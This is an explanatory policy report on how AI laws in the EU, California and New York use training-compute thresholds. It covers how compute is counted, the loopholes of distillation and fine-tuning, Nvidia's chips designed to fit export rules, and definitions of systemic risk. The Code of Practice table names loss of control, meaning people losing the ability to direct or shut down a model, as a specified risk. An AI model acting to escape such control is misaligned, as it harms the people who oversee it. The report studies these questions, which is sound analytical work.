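Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the computing used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Developers who merge models add up the models' totals. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 operations each gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold even though neither original was.

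The exception for public data is a weak point because a developer could publish a synthetic dataset and leave the computing power used to produce it out of its total. Publishing would give rivals the data, which is a deterrent, though perhaps a small one for a company that already releases its models openly. The Commission made the exception because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic data apart from the rest of the internet.

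The 10^23 indicator uses a narrower count, which includes only computing that directly adjusts the parameters.

California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good outputs. It is unclear from the text whether computing power used to generate synthetic data also counts. New York's Department of Financial Services could settle that question for its own state by rule, but in California a court or the legislature would have to settle it.

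### Estimating the total

Developers can estimate the total number of operations from their hardware or from the design of the model. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission's annex applies it to a language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. With a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation, and at 40% the result would be about 5.3 × 10^23.

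The design method uses a formula for common language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token (a word or part of a word), training takes about two operations per parameter to make the model's prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. In the annex, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, just below the EU indicator. A much smaller model, with 600 million parameters, takes 1.3 × 10^23, above the indicator, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

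Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and used 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For DeepSeek-V3, the right number to use is the 37 billion active parameters. Applying the formula to these and 14.8 trillion training tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24. Using all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU's upper threshold.

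GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, has the same kind of design. Z.ai reports that the model has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens.

| Model | Estimated training compute | EU indicator, 10^23 | EU presumption, 10^25 | California and New York, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |
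| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | Above | Below | Below |

These estimates count only the computing power used to train on the tokens in the formula. If Z.ai used another 3.2 × 10^24 operations on reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, GLM-5 would reach the threshold for the EU presumption.

A provider may use any method that it honestly believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A reported 9 × 10^24 could therefore represent a true total of 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Only a reported figure of about 7.7 × 10^24 or less rules out a true total above the threshold. A drafter could close this gap by requiring notification whenever the top of the error range crosses the threshold.

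### Who must notify, and when

In the EU, a provider must estimate the total computing power used for training before it starts the main training run, since it has to reserve the chips in advance anyway. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining its method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring the total for as long as the model exists, since later fine-tuning could push it over the threshold.

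A provider that contests the presumption must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test results. It cannot rely on its safety measures, because the Commission treats those as ways of managing a risk that still exists. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

California's SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell anyone when it starts training a frontier model. Neither SB 53 nor New York's act requires developers to publish or file their training compute, though New York's regulator could add that requirement. The leading labs generally keep these figures secret, so the public can't tell a company just below the threshold from one far below it.

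### The one-third rule

Many companies modify models that others have trained. Under the EU guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than one third as much compute as training the original model. Its duties then cover only the modification, unless the original model carried systemic risk.

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for the EU presumption. But the second company doesn't become a provider, because it used less than one third of the original compute (3 × 10^24), and the first company's own total is still 9 × 10^24. Neither company has to notify the Commission, though the first would have had to if it had done the same fine-tuning itself.

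The gap widens with bigger models. One third of Llama 3.1 405B's total is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify it without becoming a provider, though that amount would trigger the presumption for a new model. The guidelines also give no method for adding up successive modifications by different companies.

The European Commission chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more computing for a large model than for a small one. It described the rule as forward-looking and expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. In its published answers to providers' questions, the Commission calls the threshold a high one that excludes most fine-tuning. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the threshold is only an indicator of that.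 The Commission could apply the underlying test to the second company in the example, but it would first have to know about the model.

A company that modifies a model but doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power was used to train the original must use a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model carries systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. For Llama 3.1 405B, the fixed threshold is about a quarter of the one based on the model's actual training total, so a company gains nothing by claiming not to know that total.

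California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. It covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It adds the computing power used for later modifications to the original total, so a second company can turn an ordinary model into a frontier model. It is less clear whether that company becomes a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used". A company that added 2 × 10^25 operations to another company's 9 × 10^25 could argue that it had used only the smaller amount.

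### How capability escapes the count

Distillation creates the largest gap in how computing power is counted. Suppose a company uses a model with 200 billion parameters, which took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, to generate 5 trillion tokens of training text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 2 × 10^24 operations. The company then trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including the new text, which takes another 1.2 × 10^24. In the EU, the smaller model's total includes both amounts and comes to 3.2 × 10^24, less than a third of the threshold. In California, the total may include only the 1.2 × 10^24 from training.

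Counting the larger model's training would bring the total to 5.3 × 10^25 operations, but it would also classify every small model with a large parent as a systemic risk. New York attempted a compromise with its $5 million test. At $2 a chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $5 million pays for about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so even that test would not have covered the small model in this example.

Computing done when a model is used doesn't count toward the threshold. If DeepSeek-V3 writes 1,000 tokens to work out an answer, it performs about 7 × 10^13 operations. If it writes 100,000, it performs a hundred times as many and may solve much harder problems, but its training total stays the same. New York's 2025 text partly dealt with this by requiring developers to test whether running a model with "increased computational resources" would make critical harm more likely. The amended act has no equivalent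 requirement. A legislature would struggle to count these operations in advance, because customers decide how long a model runs, but it can require tests at the highest setting that customers can buy.

Better training methods are even harder for a drafter to handle, because a developer who uses them may not be trying to avoid the definition. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and took less than a tenth of the computing power to train, yet DeepSeek reported better results for it on most of the benchmarks the company ran.

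Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 raised the same problem for the leading American labs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said it could speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, IT之家 reported. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figures include the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter noted that the statement does not rule out that the largest Claude models exceeded 10^26.

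If even one of Anthropic's models was trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer, but that doesn't bring its other models under SB 53. The duties to report incidents and publish transparency reports cover only frontier models. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell outside regulation because of the 10^26 threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than a request for a threshold that would mainly catch competitors. A 10^25 threshold would still leave out DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.

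### The dispute over compute thresholds

In 2024, Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between computing power and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Small models kept outperforming larger ones, and distillation and extra computing at the time of use improved models without adding to the computing power that thresholds count. Hooker expected fixed thresholds to fail. If governments used computing thresholds anyway, she wanted them to be updated as the field changed and to be one part of a broader index of risk.

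Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds that year on narrower grounds. A developer can estimate training compute before the model can be tested, so Heim and Koessler recommended using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They advised against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

Hooker has since been proved largely right about the facts. A numerical threshold is still justified as a filter, but only where further assessment follows. The EU comes close to this approach, which Heim and Koessler proposed, but in California and New York the threshold alone determines whether the law applies.

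The EU's threshold has drawn the opposite complaint, that it covers too many models. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that, by April 2026, observers expected tens more to pass it within months, and experts and EU governments had urged an update. The Commission had made a review one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). At the lower threshold, Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above 10^23 by July 2025 and another 126 possible ones, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Counts above 10^26 are largely guesswork because developers of such models rarely publish how much computing power they used.

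Changing the compute threshold cannot satisfy both sets of critics. Llama 3.1 405B is above the 10^25 threshold, although newer models far outperform it, while GLM-5, a much stronger model, is below it. Raising the threshold to 5 × 10^25 would exempt Llama but still miss GLM-5. Lowering it to 5 × 10^24 would cover GLM-5, along with many older and weaker models. When models trained with less compute outperform models trained with more, any single threshold will include some weaker models and miss some stronger ones.

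### Testing something else

| Test | When the answer is available | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Distil a larger model, or use more computing later |
| Capability tests | After at least some training | Make the model score badly |
| Number of users | After release | Use the model only inside the company |
| Cost of training one model | Before training | Wait for prices to fall |
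| Developer's total spending on AI | Every year | Split the work between companies |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. But a developer can't know the result when it plans a training run, and the score depends on who runs the test and how much computing they allow the model. Tests therefore work better as a second stage than as the initial criterion for which companies the law covers.

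Pretraining loss is a measure that lies between computing power and capability. It shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it falls when a developer finds a better algorithm, even if the operation count stays the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. A law that relied on loss alone would encourage developers to move more training into that stage.

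A threshold based on the number of users suits harms that grow as more people use a model, such as mass persuasion. It is a bad test for catastrophic risk, because a model that only its developer's staff can use may already be able to carry out a cyberattack.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that lawmakers regulate the developer instead of the model, with a trigger such as very high annual spending on AI research and development. A qualifying company's duties could cover all its powerful models, including distilled ones and those that took 0.98 × 10^26 operations to train. A spending trigger would bring companies under the law, whereas SB 53's revenue test only removes companies that its computing threshold has already caught.

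A company that distils another developer's model, or modifies one that is free to download, might spend too little to meet a spending threshold. A drafter could cover both cases by including any company that either spends more than a set amount on AI development, counting its affiliates' spending, or trains a model above a low computing threshold. The company would then have to report incidents involving any general-purpose model it makes. Heavier duties could apply only once a model scores high enough on capability tests, with an exemption for developers whose models turn out to be harmless.

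## What firms do at a numerical threshold

AI developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a law has led a developer to stop a training run early. Chipmakers do publish their products' specifications, and since October 2022 US export controls have set numerical limits on the AI chips they can sell to China. Those limits are the closest observable parallel to the compute thresholds in AI law.

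### Chips built to fit an export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, at first restricted only chips that reached two limits at once. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gave the limits as 600 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Interconnect speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

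Nvidia's A100 chip reached both limits. A month after the rule, Chinese sellers were advertising a replacement called the A800. The Express Tribune's *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) described it as the first reported attempt by a US company to make an advanced processor for China under the new rules. Nvidia had cut the interconnect speed to 400 GB/s and left the other main specifications almost unchanged, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The A800 escaped the restriction because a chip only had to be below one of the limits. Nvidia later sold a version of its newer H100, called the H800, with an interconnect speed of 400 GB/s instead of 900. Intel also released a cut-down chip within months, according to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023).

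These chips were still good enough for advanced work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped interconnect speed, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes was the very parameter that Nvidia had designed around. Two new measures took its place:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

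An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. A lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400. It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping certain chips just below the main limits.

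The density limit was meant to stop customers from buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. If a designer divided an H100 into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would still need a licence. To avoid the density limit, the designer would have to divide the H100 into ten, bringing each chip's TPP under 1,600, and customers would then have to connect ten times as many chips. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the density limit would catch the A800 and H800. But both chips also exceeded the performance limit. They had been exempt under the 2022 rule only because it applied to chips that also had a fast interconnect, which they lacked.

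| Chip | TPP | Density | Interconnect, GB/s | Memory speed, GB/s | Over the 2022 limits | Over the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

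Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP 1.3% below the start of the lower tier, and its density was also just low enough. This time Nvidia had to cut arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's, so a training run that needs 10,000 H100s would need about 67,000 H20s at the same utilisation. But BIS had set no limit on memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. To generate an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when people use a model. The 2023 rule therefore restricted training much more than use.

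Nvidia adapted its gaming cards as well. The 2023 rule exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia soon released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too. The restrictions led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Notebookcheck. Heise's *Cat and mouse* reported that the government now looked at memory speed as well as interconnect speed. Nvidia switched to slower memory. The resulting RTX 6000D had a memory speed of about 1,398 GB/s, just under the limit of 1,400 GB/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China*.

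The policy changed direction in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee. In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 GB/s (Federal Register, 2026). A briefing on JD Supra describes these limits as covering chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD released the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, in 2024, and BIS later set the limit to include it. A product just under a threshold is therefore not always evidence that the company designed it to fit.

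By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed H200s. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, but China had restricted imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A company can get the computing power without importing chips by renting them in another country. The same month, the US tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026).

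### Measuring bunching

Nvidia said that its A800 chip met the export rules, so its reason for building the chip is clear. Firms' motives are usually hidden, so economists look instead for bunching, an unusual number of firms just on the lightly regulated side of a threshold.

Researchers first count the firms of each size. They then set aside the sizes near the threshold, fit a smooth curve to the rest and extend it across the gap. The curve estimates how many firms of each size there would be without the threshold. In the invented figures below, a rule applies to firms with 50 or more employees.

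| Employees | Expected firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46–47 | 110 | 112 | +2 |
| 48–49 | 105 | 165 | +60 |
| 50–51 | 100 | 55 | −45 |
| 52–53 | 95 | 80 | −15 |
| 54–55 | 90 | 88 | −2 |

There are 62 more firms than expected below the threshold and 62 fewer above it. This shortfall, known as the missing mass, suggests that the extra firms below the threshold would otherwise have been above it. Without the shortfall, the extra firms might have another explanation, such as managers rounding their figures. Researchers can also check whether similar spikes appear at sizes where no rule begins, and whether the spike moves when the legislature changes the threshold.

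In France, firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and take on several other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees and unusually few above. From this pattern they estimated that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The rules reduced welfare by 3.4% of GDP in their main model, which assumes that wages cannot fall freely, and by 1.3% if they can.

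Some of that bulge may come from firms misreporting their size, for example by declaring 49 employees while paying 53. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2022) compared French firms' declared headcounts with payroll records and found much weaker bunching in the payroll records.

Merging companies can adjust the value of their deal by contract. US law requires them to notify the antitrust authorities of deals above a certain value. John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), found about 40% more deals than expected just below that value. Those deals tended to have terms that gave the companies more room to negotiate or assign a low price.

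Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) shows what can happen on the exempt side of a threshold, although it does not study bunching. In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold for notifying the antitrust authorities of a merger to $50 million. Wollmann compared deals that had just become exempt with larger ones that still required notification. Among the newly exempt deals, antitrust enforcement fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. The authorities could still legally challenge these mergers, but they no longer received advance notice of them. AI laws could create the same problem if they use one number to determine both which firms have duties and which firms the regulator knows about.

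### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms and search engines, puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services count their own users and publish the result every six months.

In the first round, in early 2023, Pornhub reported 33 million users and Spotify gave no figure beyond "less than 45 million", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation to publish*. The European Commission designated Pornhub as a very large platform that December. Pornhub's entry in the Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* reads "above 45", with a note that the Commission itself determined the figure. Pornhub's owner told the press that the Commission had miscalculated, Digital Journal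 reported, and went to court.

Telegram's user count depended on which users were included. The company reported 41 million and said the relevant figure was probably lower, because only some of its functions might qualify as a platform (quoted in Euronews, 2024). The analytics firm Similarweb estimated 50.7 million users on Android phones in just seven EU countries, but many of them may only have sent private messages, which fall outside the DSA (BNN Bloomberg, *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny*, 2024). The Commission's research centre investigated the true number. Telegram was still not on the list of designated services in November 2026.

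The online fashion shop Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and only the part of the business that serves other sellers counts as a platform. Zalando claimed about 30 million users for that part, based on that part's share of sales. The EU's General Court accepted the Commission's figure of more than 83 million, because Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' products (Euronews (2025)). If the court had ruled the other way, a company could have stayed below the threshold by not collecting the data that would put it above.

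The court also read "active recipient" broadly. According to the legal scholar Marie-José Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, a platform must count people who see its content even if they never register or buy anything. But Zalando has appealed, and the Commission has not yet set a binding counting method for designation. The method can matter a lot for a platform like LinkedIn, which had 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits from people who were not logged in.

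ChatGPT's search feature had about 41.3 million EU users in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Six months later, OpenAI reported 120.4 million. The feature had been growing quickly and happened to be just under the limit at the earlier count, although a figure so close to the limit might look suspicious.

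Even then, the Commission took until 31 August 2026 to designate ChatGPT, because it first had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. It settled on a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The extra duties begin in January 2027, about 15 months after the end of the period in which OpenAI counted 120.4 million users. By September 2026 the count had reached 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

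That count covers only people who use the search feature. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) argues that the designation also excludes ordinary conversation. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) treats the question as open, because OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems" and the chat function may be one. OpenAI is so far above 45 million users that the boundary doesn't affect whether the DSA's heaviest duties apply to it. A smaller chatbot could stay under the limit by answering more questions without searching the web.

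The list of designated services cannot show whether platforms bunch below 45 million users, because it omits almost every platform below the threshold. A case under a neighbouring law, the Digital Markets Act, comes closer to showing a company changing its product in a way that affects the count. The act presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year. In July 2023 Meta limited how many items each person could list on Facebook Marketplace. The Commission had been identifying business users by their heavy selling, so the limit could have left none to count. The Commission designated Marketplace anyway, relying mainly on data from 2020 to 2022. The General Court annulled that decision in June 2026, as the law firm De Bandt's *Procedural rigor meets digital regulation* explains. Meta's motive is not on record, and it could have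 had ordinary commercial reasons for the limit.

### AI training runs near the thresholds

There is no publicly documented case of an AI developer keeping a training run below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid legal duties. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because proof would probably have to come from planning documents or a member of staff.

Statistics are unlikely to settle the question either. French researchers had exact headcounts for many thousands of firms, whereas only a few dozen models may be near 10^26, and most estimates of their compute are rough. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, a model estimated at 0.95 × 10^26 could be anywhere from about half the threshold to nearly twice it. Even exact figures would leave doubt, because there are so few models. If the smooth curve predicts two models between 0.8 and 1.0 × 10^26, chance alone would produce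 four or more about 14% of the time.

Developers also have good commercial reasons to train with less compute. Smaller models are cheaper to run for millions of customers, and chips are scarce. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, and attributed this to the better returns OpenAI got from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model. OpenAI released GPT-5 before California enacted SB 53. American export controls also limit the chips Chinese developers can buy, which may be the cause if their models cluster below the EU's threshold.

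Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below the 10^26 threshold, but the company probably wasn't staying under it deliberately, since it asked for a lower one.

At least one developer seems to have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model while an order that President Biden signed in 2023 required developers to report such training runs to the government. Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 3 is well above that threshold, and xAI finished the main stage of training in early January 2025, about two weeks before President Trump revoked the order. Reporting is a light duty, though, so this is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a heavy one.

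### What makes a number easy to game

Companies seem most likely to move below a threshold when they can do so easily. Nvidia could reduce the A800's interconnect speed without designing a new chip, and it had the A800 on sale within a month. A compute threshold is harder to avoid if the developer has to give up capability, but much easier if the developer can shift computation to activities the law does not count.

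A larger jump in duties at the threshold also gives more developers a reason to stay below it. Suppose a set of duties costs $6 million and applies in full above 10^26 operations, and every further 10^25 operations adds $3 million in profit. A developer whose ideal run uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations would gain $3 million by crossing the threshold but pay $6 million for the duties, so it stops below. A developer aiming for 1.3 × 10^26 would gain $9 million, so it crosses. Every developer whose ideal run lies between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^26 has a reason to stop at the threshold. If the duties instead cost $1 million for each further 10^25 operations, none of them would have a reason to stop.

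SB 53 has a jump of this kind at its revenue threshold, so a company with revenue of $495 million might delay a contract until January. The largest labs have less incentive to stay below the computing threshold, because they already publish safety frameworks and probably have at least one model above 10^26 operations. A newer company that is about to train its first such model has more to gain from staying below it.

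A company that reports its own figure can also change the count without changing the product. This is harder when others can check the figure. A customer can test a chip's interconnect speed, and the Commission could compare Telegram's user numbers with outside traffic data. Training compute leaves no comparable trace in a finished model, especially when the developer keeps the number of parameters and training tokens secret. SB 53 does not require developers to file their compute totals, so California cannot count how many models were trained with just under 10^26 operations.

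## Defining systemic and catastrophic risk

A compute threshold can determine which models a law covers, but the dangers their developers must look for need a separate definition. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" by training compute and a "catastrophic risk" by the size and cause of the damage. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" both to name a class of models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and to describe the harms that providers of those models must assess and reduce. A provider that shows its model isn't advanced enough for the class therefore also shows that the model poses no systemic risk, whatever damage it could do.

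### What counts as systemic risk

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) quotes the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the companies that build products on a model.

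The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths, sum of money or period of time, so harm that builds up slowly across millions of people can still qualify. But the risk must be "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as those at or above the level "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". If a much weaker model poses the same danger, a provider can argue that the danger isn't specific to those capabilities. This argument could exclude many everyday harms, such as biased answers, spam and leaked personal data, because weaker models caused them too.

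In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the capability level that defines systemic risk to change as models improve. This saves legislators from rewriting the definition, but the definition then compares a model with its rivals instead of measuring how dangerous it is.

Suppose a rule covers only models that match the most advanced ones, and experts consider a model dangerous once it can complete half the tasks in a test of hacking skill. The best models today complete 60%, and so does a new model from the imaginary company Alder, so the rule covers it. Two years later the best models complete 95%, and another company releases a model that completes 60%. That company can argue that the rule doesn't apply because its model is far less capable than the most advanced ones. The best argument for a relative measure is that by then people may have fixed the weaknesses that a 60% model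 can find. This is less convincing for biological weapons, because defences against them may improve more slowly.

The word "recorded" leaves open whether models that a developer has tested but not released count among the most advanced. If they do, fewer of the models on sale will match the most advanced.

### Two routes into the class

Under Article 51, a model enters the class automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, which the act presumes above 10^25 training operations. A model also enters if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the power to designate complements the threshold, and each decision should rest on an overall assessment of several criteria.

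Annex XIII lists those criteria. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, they are the model's number of parameters, training data, training compute (or a substitute such as cost or energy use), kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact because of its reach. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents.

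The annex gives no weights to its criteria, so a company can't design a model to fall just outside them as Nvidia did with its chips. But the Commission has to know about a model before it can apply the annex. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities. For models that a provider trains itself, the guidelines treat the compute threshold as the only trigger for notification until the Commission adopts further benchmarks. A model that matches the most capable ones after only 5 × 10^24 operations of training is therefore in the class and subject to all its duties, but its provider has no clear duty to notify the Commission.

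Under the guidelines, a provider's extra duties begin as soon as its model crosses the compute threshold. If the Commission later designates a model below the threshold for its equivalent capabilities or impact, the duties begin on the day the provider learns of the decision. A developer efficient enough to stay below the threshold can reasonably expect to sell a model for months before anyone enforces the extra duties.

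### Arguing a model out of the class

A provider above the threshold can argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that its model is an exception, for example because it lacks high-impact capabilities. *Article 52* requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments". Under the guidelines, the evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A provider at 1.1 × 10^25 operations should find it easier to make this case than one at 8 × 10^25.

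The provider can instead concede that the model has the capabilities but argue that its particular characteristics prevent systemic risk. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for this argument, so it is hard to see what the provider could argue.

If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. If it does, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

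As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation or successful rebuttal, or to have published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. The AI Office nevertheless treats some providers as having models in this class. Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal questions on 24 August and put additional ones to providers of models with systemic risk. The scientific panel first met in person on 23 November, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Without a published decision, companies just below the threshold have no example of how the Commission weighs the criteria in Annex XIII.

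### How the Code of Practice narrows the phrase

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must always assess four specified risks.

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helping people to carry out attacks, or causing accidents, with such weapons or materials |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably |
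| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

Signatories must also look for other risks. They start by listing risks of the five types in Article 3(65). The code gives examples, such as risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, economic security and democratic processes. Signatories then check each risk against three essential characteristics, which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). They also consider features that make a risk more serious, such as how fast the harm would happen and whether anyone could reverse it. Finally, they decide which of the risks are systemic.

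Suppose Alder lists discrimination as a risk, notes that much weaker models also discriminate, and concludes that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. It can then drop discrimination from the rest of the assessment. The AI Office could object, because Alder has to describe this process to it and the code calls for a good-faith reading. But Alder makes the initial decision, and the office would have to show that the risk meets a condition that has no numerical threshold.

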